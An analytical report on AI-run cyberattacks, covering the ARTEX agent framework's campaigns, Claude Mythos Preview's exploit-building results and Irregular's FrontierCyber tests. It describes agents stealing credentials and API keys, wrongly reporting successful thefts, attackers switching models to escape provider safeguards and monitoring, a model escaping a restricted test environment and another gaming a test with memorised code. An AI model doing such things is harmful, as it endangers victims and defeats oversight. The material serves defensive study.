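Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups. Microsoft's naming system identifies Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon as Chinese, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet as North Korean. Microsoft considers Storm-0940 aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes the sixth group, Storm-3358, as financially motivated, though some press accounts list it with the Chinese state groups.

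Autumn-27 withdrew the original code on 8 October and denied involvement in the attacks. By then other developers had copied it, and in late November the security company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants. The Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of the project and began selling a commercial version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

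### Exposed control panels

ARTEX operators work through a web console, and many left theirs reachable from the public internet, so anyone who scans the internet can count them. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that Check Point found 2,557 hosts that were running ARTEX or had run it before, of which 1,608 were reachable at the time. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 1,465 in early November. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) explains that about 650 of those were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which left roughly 815 that looked like separate deployments.

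The two companies' counts are fairly close, given that they scanned separately and ARTEX was spreading quickly. The FBI's alert gives a figure of more than 1,600. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) mentions a press report that attributes this figure to Censys, but the figure fits Check Point's count better.

These figures don't show how many attackers there are, because one operator can run hundreds of consoles and some users are probably security testers with permission, as Censys acknowledges. Censys found other threat tools on 155 of its hosts (10.6%), which makes malicious use more likely but doesn't prove it, since legitimate testers use some of the same tools. Server locations also give little help in identifying the operators, because attackers routinely rent servers abroad. Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*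 reports that 726 of the hosts were in the United States, 387 in Hong Kong and 177 in China.

The counts also miss any console behind a firewall or on a private network, where ARTEX still works. Capture–recapture on the two companies' lists would not help estimate their number, because both scans miss the same consoles.

### Ten attackers' databases

Ten of the ARTEX installations that Check Point found were misconfigured and exposed their entire databases. These databases are probably the best public evidence of how criminals use AI agents, because they contain the instructions, the targets and the failures.

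Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) describes an operator who used two ARTEX systems to obtain certificates for signing iPhone apps. The systems worked on ten services from 14 to 29 October, while the operator mostly asked for progress updates. The agents took more than 300 certificates with their passwords, but only three were usable. They processed about 36 billion tokens. Check Point estimated that the AI models cost $700 to $1,500, or about $230 to $500 per usable certificate.

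It also comes to 3.6 billion tokens per target, 72 times the limit of 50 million per attempt in AISI's experiments. The comparison is loose because many agents and attempts shared the 3.6 billion. Still, at 2 to 4 cents per million tokens, this criminal could afford far more computation per target on a modest budget than most evaluators allow.

Another operator pointed the agents at 13 sites that trade accounts for Chinese mobile games. In about five days, the agents collected more than 190,000 sets of login data, and a sample suggested that 3.3% of them, or about 6,000, still worked. Counting stolen items would overstate the useful results of these two campaigns by a factor of 30 for the logins and 100 for the certificates.

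The third campaign tried to steal cryptocurrency. Over four days the agents exchanged 400,791 messages while pursuing 292 objectives and reported 230 security findings. Some of the findings were serious, but the attacker earned nothing. The agents sometimes mistook a normal response from a payment system for proof of a successful theft. IT-Online says the operator gave no further prompts after setting the initial goals, but Spider's Web reports that the operator let the system look for new victims after the first attempts brought in no money, so a person may have changed the plan at least once.

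GTG-1002's copies of Claude made similar mistakes a year earlier, and so did the ARTEMIS agent in the Stanford-led test. An agent left alone for days can wrongly conclude that a step succeeded and act on that belief for a long time before anyone checks.

Check Point's evidence is limited because it comes from ten databases, about 0.6% of the reachable consoles, whose owners failed to secure their own servers. The campaigns it described were financially motivated. A state group careful enough to secure its database would not appear in the sample, and it would probably also choose its targets and check its results more carefully. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, found the South Korean bank attacks partly because those attackers, too, had left directories of prompts and session histories open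 to the public.

### Decoys that the agents mistook for AI services

Amazon runs MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of decoy systems that imitate services attackers often look for. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, some of these decoys received requests from ARTEX agents. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains that the agents stole keys to paid AI services and used them to fund AI requests that helped them find more keys. When the agents tried to use Amazon's decoys as AI services, they sent their working memory to the decoys, as they would to any AI model, and so gave Amazon records of their campaigns.

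The records listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that the attackers had not necessarily breached all of them. Amazon attributed the activity with moderate confidence to several separate groups linked to China, based on the language of the prompts, the time zones, the choice of targets and the tools. The operators had also told the agents to leave out targets in mainland China.

This method catches only agents that send requests to AI services they have found on the internet. An agent whose operator pays for a model or runs one on private hardware would not send its memory to a decoy. The stolen keys also make provider logs harder to interpret, since the requests appear under the legitimate owners' accounts.

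A decoy can also help to distinguish an agent from a human hacker. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes an intruder that correctly used an unfamiliar tool within 348 milliseconds of reading its description, then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. Its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed strategy. Amazon reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools and that a fixed script could not have used them, but it was only moderately confident that the intruder was autonomous. The session is good evidence of speed, but a decoy is built to let intruders in, so it can't show whether the same agent would have broken into a well-defended system.

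### The 2,250 ConnectWise tenants

Accounts of ARTEX disagree on how many organisations Storm-0940 broke into when it attacked customers of ConnectWise, an American company that sells software to IT service providers. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup product had standing permission to access customers' Microsoft 365 tenants, the separate areas that the service keeps for each organisation. In October 2026 the attackers obtained the product's credentials, which let them sign in without any employee's password. ConnectWise has not explained how they got the credentials.

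According to Infosecurity Magazine, the FBI said in its alert that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2250 downstream tenants". Three weeks earlier, Microsoft had written that Storm-0940 used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, 2026). The figure almost certainly counts attempts, because Microsoft runs the sign-in system and was the original source of the number, and the press accounts of the alert mention no additional evidence.

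Huntress, a security company that monitors some of the affected organisations, published smaller counts than Microsoft did. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports both sets.

| Tenants | What the number counts | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,250 | Attempted sign-ins | Microsoft |
| Almost 1,000 | Sign-in activity from the attacker's address | Huntress |
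| More than 300 | Successful sign-ins | Huntress |
| 162 | Unauthorised sign-ins confirmed by 16 October | Huntress |
| 2 | Tenants examined in which the application took administrator rights and added new credentials | Huntress |

The attackers therefore gained access to at least about 300 tenants, and the total is unknown. If the success rate of about 30% among Huntress's customers applied to all 2,250 tenants, the attackers would have got into roughly 700, but those customers may not be typical. Attempts on 16 tenants in policy and national security work failed largely because most of those organisations did not use ConnectWise.

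A successful sign-in also does not mean that the attackers took data. Huntress found no evidence of tampering with files or mailboxes in the two tenants it examined closely. Exame's *Hackers ligados à China usam IA em ataque global via Connect Wise* (2026) adds that the available records do not necessarily include every time someone reads data. ConnectWise could not settle the question because it cannot see into its customers' tenants, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026). Of these sources, only victims' records can confirm damage, but each victim sees only its own part of the attack and may not keep the necessary logs.

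Microsoft's summary also gives a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, which many reports combined with the figure of 2,250 tenants. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) explains that the rate comes from a separate activity. From 10 to 14 October, the group tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. It failed more than 151,000 times, with a peak of 2,900 failures per minute, and Microsoft saw no successes.

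The attack on the tenants may have needed little intelligence from either the attackers or the AI. Huntress saw the attackers go through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested a simple script with a list of targets. The number of tenants they could reach depended on how many customers had trusted one application, so it reflects the value of the stolen credentials much more than the AI's capability.

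### What "under three hours" describes

Microsoft reported multiple instances in which ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and the FBI reported the same for some intrusions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) says this happened "often", which is a stronger claim than either made. Microsoft also stated that most of the targeting failed. Nobody has published the number of intrusions or their median time, so the three-hour figure describes only the fastest cases.

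Speed also depends on what the attacker has at the start. Help Net Security describes an agent that went from searching public code for secrets to taking data from a company's cloud key store in five minutes. Black Engineer reports that in a case at Barracuda, an attack that began with an unused cloud key compromised about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it. An agent with a valid key can skip the hardest part of an intrusion, so these times can't be compared with those of an attack that starts from nothing.

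The fastest cases are still useful for planning a defence, because a company that takes a day to respond to an alert would be too late for them, however rare they are. But they can't be used to estimate how well ARTEX usually performs.

### Why a state-aligned group would use a free tool

Microsoft found that ARTEX speeds up work that these groups already did and introduces no new attack techniques. Besides ARTEX, Storm-0940 had the stolen ConnectWise credentials, its own infrastructure and an interest in particular industries. Using one free tool does not lower an operation to the amateur level on RAND's scale. The evidence does not show that Storm-0940 had nothing better than ARTEX, or that ARTEX is as good as a state's own tools.

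Salt Typhoon is a clearer example. It had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies by the end of 2024, before ARTEX existed, and has now adopted the tool as well. Its use of ARTEX gives only a lower bound on its capabilities, and its earlier intrusions show that it can do more.

A capable group has good reasons to prefer a public tool when one is sufficient. As with zero-days, every use of a private tool risks exposing it. Using a public tool also saves development time and makes the attacker harder to identify, because criminals, states and legitimate testers all use the same tool. Microsoft dates Storm-0940's use of ARTEX in attacks to as early as September 2026, within about two months of the tool's release.

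ARTEX's main drawback is that it is easy to detect. By default it does not conceal its activity, and its bursts of varied requests and rapid retries stand out in a target's logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, said that tools of this kind "trade stealth for speed" and warned that future ones may not. A state that needs to stay inside a network for years would probably not use ARTEX in this form. The ARTEX operations that investigators have seen are therefore more likely to be ones where the attacker did not mind being discovered or expected to finish before the defenders could react.

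The choice of model is another reason to treat these cases as a lower bound. The FBI found that attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models because these models balanced capability with low cost and seldom refused work described as penetration testing. The same framework could do more with a stronger model or with people checking its results. Even so, a public framework and a cheap model were enough for several real compromises, largely because many targets had weak passwords or no multi-factor authentication.

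### Whether outsiders will keep seeing these attacks

GTG-1002 was discovered because its operators used a model whose developer monitored its use. An attacker can avoid such monitoring by running an open-weight model on private hardware, where no provider keeps logs. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay written before ARTEX became known, argues that attackers will probably leave commercial services if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks do not need the best models.

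The ten databases contain some evidence for each of these conditions. The operators mostly used cheap Chinese models, which were good enough for the weak targets they chose. American models appeared in three of the ten databases. Check Point saw safeguards interfere only when an operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5. That operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models, so Anthropic's logs could have shown at most the beginning of the operation.

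Attackers who use a Chinese model may not be running it privately, however. DeepSeek's models are available both as a paid service and for download, and the published accounts do not make clear which the attackers used. Those who paid for the service left logs with a provider, but if the provider does not share them, Western defenders are in much the same position as if the model had been run privately. Attackers can also divide their work among AI systems, as in the South Korean case, where they used DeepSeek together with Claude Code and Grok. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that ARTEX's activity is not visible in any one company's data.

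Some attackers have reasons to stay with commercial services. The best closed models are still some months ahead of open-weight ones, running a large model privately requires expensive hardware, and stolen keys let thieves use commercial models for free. But a well-resourced actor can afford the hardware and is more likely than a petty criminal to think secrecy is worth the cost. The most capable attackers will therefore probably be the first to disappear from provider logs.

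A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose provider logs reveal half of all AI-run operations, victims' records reveal 10% and attackers' mistakes reveal 5%, each independently of the others. The chance that at least one source reveals a given operation is:

1 − (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 57%

Without the provider logs, the chance that the public learns of an operation falls to 1 − (0.9 × 0.95), or about 15%. If attackers ran 100 operations a year before the change and 400 after it, the public would learn of about 57 in each case. The count of known attacks would stay flat while the real number quadrupled. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, but the same thing can happen whenever detection falls as attacks increase.

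ARTEX has so far made AI-run attacks easier to observe. Within four months of its release, investigators had counted its consoles, read its databases and received its agents' memory. Much of this depended on errors that attackers can easily correct, such as leaving a database without a password. According to Check Point, in text carried by IT Voice, all the operations in one of its reports came to light through attackers' errors or providers' monitoring, not through the victims' own controls. The ConnectWise attack is a partial exception, since Huntress noticed the sign-ins in its customers' tenants.

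Decoys and victims' records should remain useful for longer than the other sources, because an agent has to contact its target wherever its model runs. The essay recommends building decoys to draw information out of AI agents, and testing how well models can avoid detection. The testing may be more urgent, because investigators now recognise agents largely by their speed and noise, and an attacker who is willing to wait can tell an agent to slow down.

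## Claude Mythos Preview, a model withheld from the public

Anyone can download and test ARTEX, but when an AI laboratory withholds a model, outsiders have to rely on the laboratory's own account unless it gives them a way to check it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it generally, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

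### Known flaws and graded crashes

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, which was already public. One test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites. Mozilla had since patched them. Anthropic asked both models to turn the flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

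These figures count successful attempts, not the different flaws each model could exploit, so many of the 181 exploits may have used the same few flaws. Opus 4.6 found the flaws, although Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the result as 181 usable attacks made from flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox and other outer defences, so an attacker would need to chain these exploits with others to take over a real user's computer.

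Anthropic also runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they cause, from level 1 (a basic crash) to level 5 (full control of what the program does next). Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and reached level 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5, all in fully patched software.

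Mythos Preview therefore caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 caused almost no serious ones to compare with. Mythos Preview still reached Level 5 in only about 0.14% of runs. Each entry point got only one run, so the count of ten Level 5 results is a lower bound.

### The search for unknown flaws

When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview some known Linux flaws, the model referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. Anthropic also had it search for zero-days in an open-path test, because it can't have memorised flaws that nobody had reported.

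The scaffold was simple. Anthropic put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, started Claude Code there and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one, and separate agents then examined different files. A final agent checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. They found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but the total is a fairer measure of the cost because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. If "several dozen" means about 40, the average cost per finding was less than $500. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about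 $10,000 and found, among other things, a 16-year-old flaw that Anthropic thought would be hard to exploit.

The most serious published example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let an attacker on the internet take full control of some servers. Mythos Preview found the flaw and built a working exploit in several hours, without human help after the first request. An outside company had used Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

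Carlini and colleagues also report failures. Mythos Preview could not remotely exploit any of the Linux flaws it found, even after several thousand scans, though it did build nearly a dozen exploit chains that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. It also found a flaw that might let an attacker escape from a virtual machine but could not build a working exploit for it.

These results are good evidence of what the model could do, but they don't measure its lead over public models, because Anthropic did not publish an identical search with Opus 4.6. It did say that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked".

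### Committing to a secret finding

When Anthropic announced the model, makers had not yet patched more than 99% of the flaws it had found. Describing them would have helped attackers, but keeping quiet would have left outsiders with nothing to check. Anthropic's solution was a cryptographic commitment, which works as follows:

1. Anthropic writes a document *d* that describes a flaw or contains an exploit.
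2. It computes *h* = H(*d*), where H is a public hash function that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. Changing one character of *d* gives a completely different *h*.
3. It publishes *h* and keeps *d* secret.
4. After the flaw is fixed, it publishes *d*.
5. Anyone can compute H(*d*) and confirm that the result matches *h*.

Nobody can feasibly work out *d* from *h*, as long as *d* is too detailed to guess. Anthropic also can't feasibly prepare two different documents with the same hash and choose between them later. With SHA-3-224, the function Anthropic used in April, finding such a pair would take about 2¹¹² (5 × 10³³) attempts.

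A match proves that Anthropic had the document when it published the hash. Until Anthropic releases the document, the hash proves nothing about the contents, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files "could be empty". After the release, other researchers can test the exploit on the unpatched software and judge the flaw's importance. They still can't tell from the hash whether a model or a person found the flaw, how reliably the model would find it again, or how many attempts failed.

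An outsider also has to count the commitments that stay unopened, because someone who commits to 100 predictions and opens only the five correct ones will look remarkably accurate.

### How many commitments Anthropic has opened

The April announcement contained 15 hashes, and Anthropic promised to replace each one with the corresponding document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. On 17 July the deadline had not passed, and Anthropic had not replaced any of the hashes, even the one for a cryptography flaw that had become public on the day of the announcement.

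Anthropic (2026) has since started a much larger public ledger, which on 2 November 2026 held 7,349 hashes from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The accompanying lists of public advisories name about 98 distinct findings, or 1.3% of the entries. Anthropic may also have revealed findings that have no advisory, so 98 is the minimum number revealed.

This ledger uses a different hash function and document format from the 15 original commitments, and Anthropic has not linked the two sets, so opening a ledger entry does not open an original commitment. One revealed flaw, in the virtual machine software Firecracker, fits a description in the April announcement, but only the original document could confirm that the two are the same flaw.

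The ledger also has a safeguard against selective opening. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash, and it marks any finding it withdraws. But the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date it published the hash, so a sceptic should rely on the date of the first public copy.

*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity's June 2026 audit for the security company VulnCheck, found that the ledger showed only 27 revealed findings and that ten others had passed Anthropic's 90-day disclosure period. The FreeBSD flaw was missing, although Anthropic has since added it. In several cases the patch seemed to be older than Anthropic's report, which may mean that someone else had found the flaw first. A genuine finding was therefore not necessarily a zero-day when Anthropic reported it.

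The ledger also shows how much work it takes to confirm the flaws a model reports. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates. Security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the software's maintainers, more than 3,000 of them without an independent check, and the maintainers had patched 629. A patch is stronger evidence of a real flaw than a security firm's confirmation, because maintainers have less reason to favour Anthropic. But patches lag far behind reports, so the number of patches is a poor measure of how many flaws are real.

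Claude's severity ratings deserve caution despite their high overall agreement with human ratings. In April, human reviewers agreed exactly with the model on 89% of 198 reports, and Anthropic suggested that the model might have found over a thousand more critical flaws. By November, agreement was 88% across 1,868 ratings. But Claude rated 302 of these flaws critical, and the firms agreed on only 170 (56%). Most of the overall agreement came from the larger number of flaws that both rated high.

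### Exploit development and N-days

Outside researchers soon published tests better suited to the model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on two of them on 22 May. ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and scores each exploit automatically. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the researchers checked the results and transcripts. ExploitGym, from a group of universities and a research institute, has 898 known flaws in open-source projects, V8 and Linux. Anthropic ran its models for two hours on each flaw, with some of the software's defences switched off.

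The same post includes a test in which models steal simulated money from 12 smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, largely because it was the only one to break all 12. The dollar figure is a poor measure of skill because a few valuable contracts can dominate the total.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested on 8 June how quickly a model could turn a new patch into an attack. They compared Mythos Preview with public Claude models whose safeguards they had turned off, so refusals do not explain the differences. They gave the models 18 recent Firefox patches and 21 Windows kernel patches. Windows was harder because the models did not have its source code.

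| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, full control of V8 | 21 of 41 | 0 for other models in the same scaffold; 2 for one model in a private scaffold |
| ExploitGym, exploits of the intended flaw | 157 of 898 | 15 for Opus 4.6 |
| Firefox patches, crash | 14 of 18 | 11 for Opus 4.8 |
| Firefox patches, working exploit | 8 of 18 | 2 for Opus 4.8 |
| Windows patches, crash | 18 of 21 | 15 for Opus 4.8 |
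| Windows patches, full control of the machine | 8 of 21 | 0 for Opus 4.8 |

On both sets of patches, the public model was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at causing a crash but far worse at building a working exploit. Defenders often need only the crash, because it proves that a flaw is real, but attackers need the exploit.

Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. These are the best times from three attempts at each stage, so an attacker making one attempt at a time would usually need longer. The fixes in this test had typically been visible in Mozilla's public code for 19 days before users received them, so an attacker could have had an exploit well before the update. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. RAND's earlier estimate of $30,000 for the labour behind an exploit is not directly comparable, because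 it also covered finding the flaw.

These tests omit parts of a real attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, and the Windows exploits worked only for someone who already had a limited account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

### XBOW's independent test

XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, tested Mythos Preview at Anthropic's invitation. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes XBOW's main benchmark, which uses old versions of open-source web applications with known flaws. A model can take up to 80 actions, such as running a script, and passes only if it demonstrates a working attack.

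In XBOW's test, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models also had the source code. This improvement is substantial but much smaller than the increase from 2 to 181 in the Firefox test. The results can both be right because Opus 4.6 already had the skill that XBOW measured but almost entirely lacked the one measured in the Firefox test.

The model was strongest when reading source code. But taking away the live website hurt its performance more than taking away the code did, even though every flaw in the benchmark was visible in the code. Mythos Preview also tended to exaggerate the practical importance of its findings. When XBOW asked it to judge whether commands were safe to run on a client's website, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6.

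Ziegler also found that other models could do better for the same money if they had more time. XBOW expected Mythos Preview to cost five times as much as an Opus model. A well-resourced actor would care less about the price difference than a company that scans its code every day.

XBOW has an interest in concluding that a model needs a system like its own, but Tenable, another security vendor, also reports noisy results. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* says the findings needed heavy checking and changed from run to run on the same input. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute independently found an improvement over earlier models, including on the institute's simulated networks.

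### Attempts to reproduce the findings

Critics argued that much cheaper models could find the same flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested this for AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. He gave eight small or cheap models the faulty function from FreeBSD, with some context, and all of them identified the flaw. One of the eight also fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and another partly explained it.

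Choosing the right function was a large part of the original task. The prompt for OpenBSD also asked the models to consider the type of arithmetic that caused the flaw. Fort acknowledges the test does not show that these models could find and exploit the flaws on their own. He argues that a good scaffold would narrow the models' search, and that the scaffold matters more than the model.

False alarms were a larger problem. In a follow-up test, Fort gave six of the models the fixed version of the FreeBSD function three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. If one function in 1,000 were faulty and a model raised a false alarm on two-thirds of the sound ones, it would flag about 667 functions to find one real flaw. The false alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary code than on code that has just been repaired, but detection alone is clearly a poor measure of a model's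 usefulness. One model made no mistakes, but with only three runs, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

The security company Semgrep tried to match Anthropic's conditions more closely. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* recounts that Semgrep ran Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and open models in Claude Code and told them which file to search, but not what to look for. None found the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw. This is evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws without help, but failures are weak evidence here too, because Anthropic itself needed a thousand runs across many files on OpenBSD. AISLE later found the FreeBSD flaw again with cheap models in a fuller scaffold, but did not claim to have done the same for OpenBSD.

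### Selective examples and commercial interest

Anthropic chose which findings to describe, and it benefits when people believe its model is unusually powerful. It also planned to charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" after a Mythos Preview scan of his code found one real vulnerability, of low severity. Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more vulnerabilities in his code, though he conceded those may have been easier to find.

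One reply is that curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Fort disputes this in comments on the essay, saying that AISLE's system found six more vulnerabilities in curl after Mythos Preview's scan. A strong scaffold can therefore beat a stronger model on at least one target. The result was very different in Firefox, where Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, 271 of which the essay attributes to Mythos Preview. Neither project is typical, and the systems had unequal budgets in both comparisons.

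The critics also have commercial interests. AISLE competes with Anthropic's approach, and the essay notes that Bruce Schneier advises AISLE, whose work he cited when he called the model marketing hype. The most useful evidence therefore comes from tests with fixed tasks and automatic scoring, such as ExploitBench, where neither Anthropic nor its critics could choose which results to count.

### How far ahead it was

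Mythos Preview's lead depended heavily on the task. It was better than public models at finding flaws, but probably not by much, and a good scaffold or a larger budget could make up some of the difference. Its results in general hacking tests were close to GPT-5.5's, a cheaper public model, although some evaluators had tested the weaker early version of Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview had a large lead in building exploits. On ExploitGym it succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.6, and in June it still built four times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 gained full control on only one or two of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. In July, Opus 5, which Anthropic had deliberately not trained for such work, was still well behind Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

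A lead of several months fits this evidence better than one of years. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. On 6 October, Anthropic let qualifying security professionals apply for access to its most capable models with fewer cyber restrictions. By then the public could also buy Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5, so part of the remaining gap depended on who had permission to use the capability.

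## GPT-6 Astra tested on real systems with no planted flaw

Anthropic's searches for unknown flaws resembled a real attack, but they could not measure Mythos Preview's lead because no other model did the same search. FrontierCyber, a benchmark that Irregular introduced in June 2026, is meant to make such searches comparable by giving each model the same goal and starting point. The models attack phones, browsers and databases in which nobody has planted a flaw. In September, Irregular published results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month. It was the first model that OpenAI rated as having Critical cyber capabilities.

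### One goal, any route

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* defines each challenge by three components:

- The environment is the system under attack, such as a phone, a router, a database or a network. It keeps its normal defences wherever the test set-up can support them.
- The objective is the result the model must achieve, such as reading private messages, running code on a server or keeping control of a phone after it restarts.
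- The configuration is the model's starting position, which includes its access, tools, information and budget.

In one challenge, the model starts inside a phone app that has no special permissions and has to copy a file from the Downloads folder. In another, the only way in is an incoming text message, and one model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice assistant. Installing one extra app or switching on one service can create or remove a way in, so each result applies only to the exact set-up that Irregular tested.

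Irregular hides a secret value where a model can reach it only by achieving the objective. A model that recovers the value has succeeded, whatever route it took. The graders therefore don't have to know the route beforehand or trust the model's own report, which is useful because agents like those in ARTEX sometimes claim break-ins that never happened.

Planting flaws would make grading easier, but a model may remember the original code and notice what the testers changed. Irregular saw this when it tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on flaws planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs reviewers examined. In some of these runs, memory only supported a finding the model had already made, so fewer than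 80% may have depended on it. Cutting off the internet doesn't solve this problem, but an unaltered system has no planted change to spot.

### Predicted difficulty and partial success

An open-path test has no planted flaw, so nobody knows in advance how hard a flaw will be to find, or even whether there is one that any attacker could use. Irregular therefore estimates the difficulty before the test from the programming language, how much of the code the model can see, how thoroughly people have already searched it, how often they found flaws, how many steps an attack would probably need and how strong the defences are. For a phone, it starts with the score for the most similar software, such as a browser, and adjusts it for the attacker's way in, the objective and the phone's settings.

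These estimates sort the challenges into four bands, called Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. After the test, Irregular compares its predictions with the models' results across the whole suite, because one prediction may be wrong and one run may succeed by luck.

Irregular also gives separate credit for partial progress. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes how Irregular places tripwires in the target. For example, a phone's browser should not be able to find out which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found an unknown flaw in the browser's protections, even if it never reaches its goal.

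Experts judge most partial results, with help from an AI grader calibrated against their scores, so partial credit is less objective than checking whether a model recovered a secret value. It still makes failures more informative, because a model that finds a flaw but can't finish the exploit is probably closer to success than one that finds nothing, and might succeed with a larger budget or some human help. However, Irregular gave no partial scores for Astra.

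### Comparing models on one snapshot

Real systems change constantly. A maker may patch a flaw, or someone may publish it. Once a flaw is public, the test measures whether a model can exploit a known flaw (an N-day) rather than discover a new one. Irregular therefore records the challenges, software versions, configurations, scoring rules and date of each evaluation as a snapshot. It compares models only if they ran on the same snapshot at the same time, because even an unchanged snapshot can get easier as flaws in the old software become public.

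Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives an extreme example of how much a test's timing matters. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, had to escape from a restricted environment for running code. In the software's public code history, it found that developers had merged a fix for a flaw 55 minutes before the test began, and it guessed that the installed version still had the flaw. Sol escaped within five hours of the merge, and the fix reached users four days later. If the test had begun a day earlier, Sol would have had to find a flaw without this clue.

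In that first evaluation, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 9.6%. When Irregular tested the model again for comparison with Astra, Sol solved 34 of 226, or 15%. Irregular does not explain the increase, which could have come from different challenges, newly published flaws or a better scaffold. Astra solved 86 of the 226, or 38%, which is 2.5 times Sol's rate on the same snapshot. Using Sol's first score instead would inflate the ratio to four.

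### Results by difficulty

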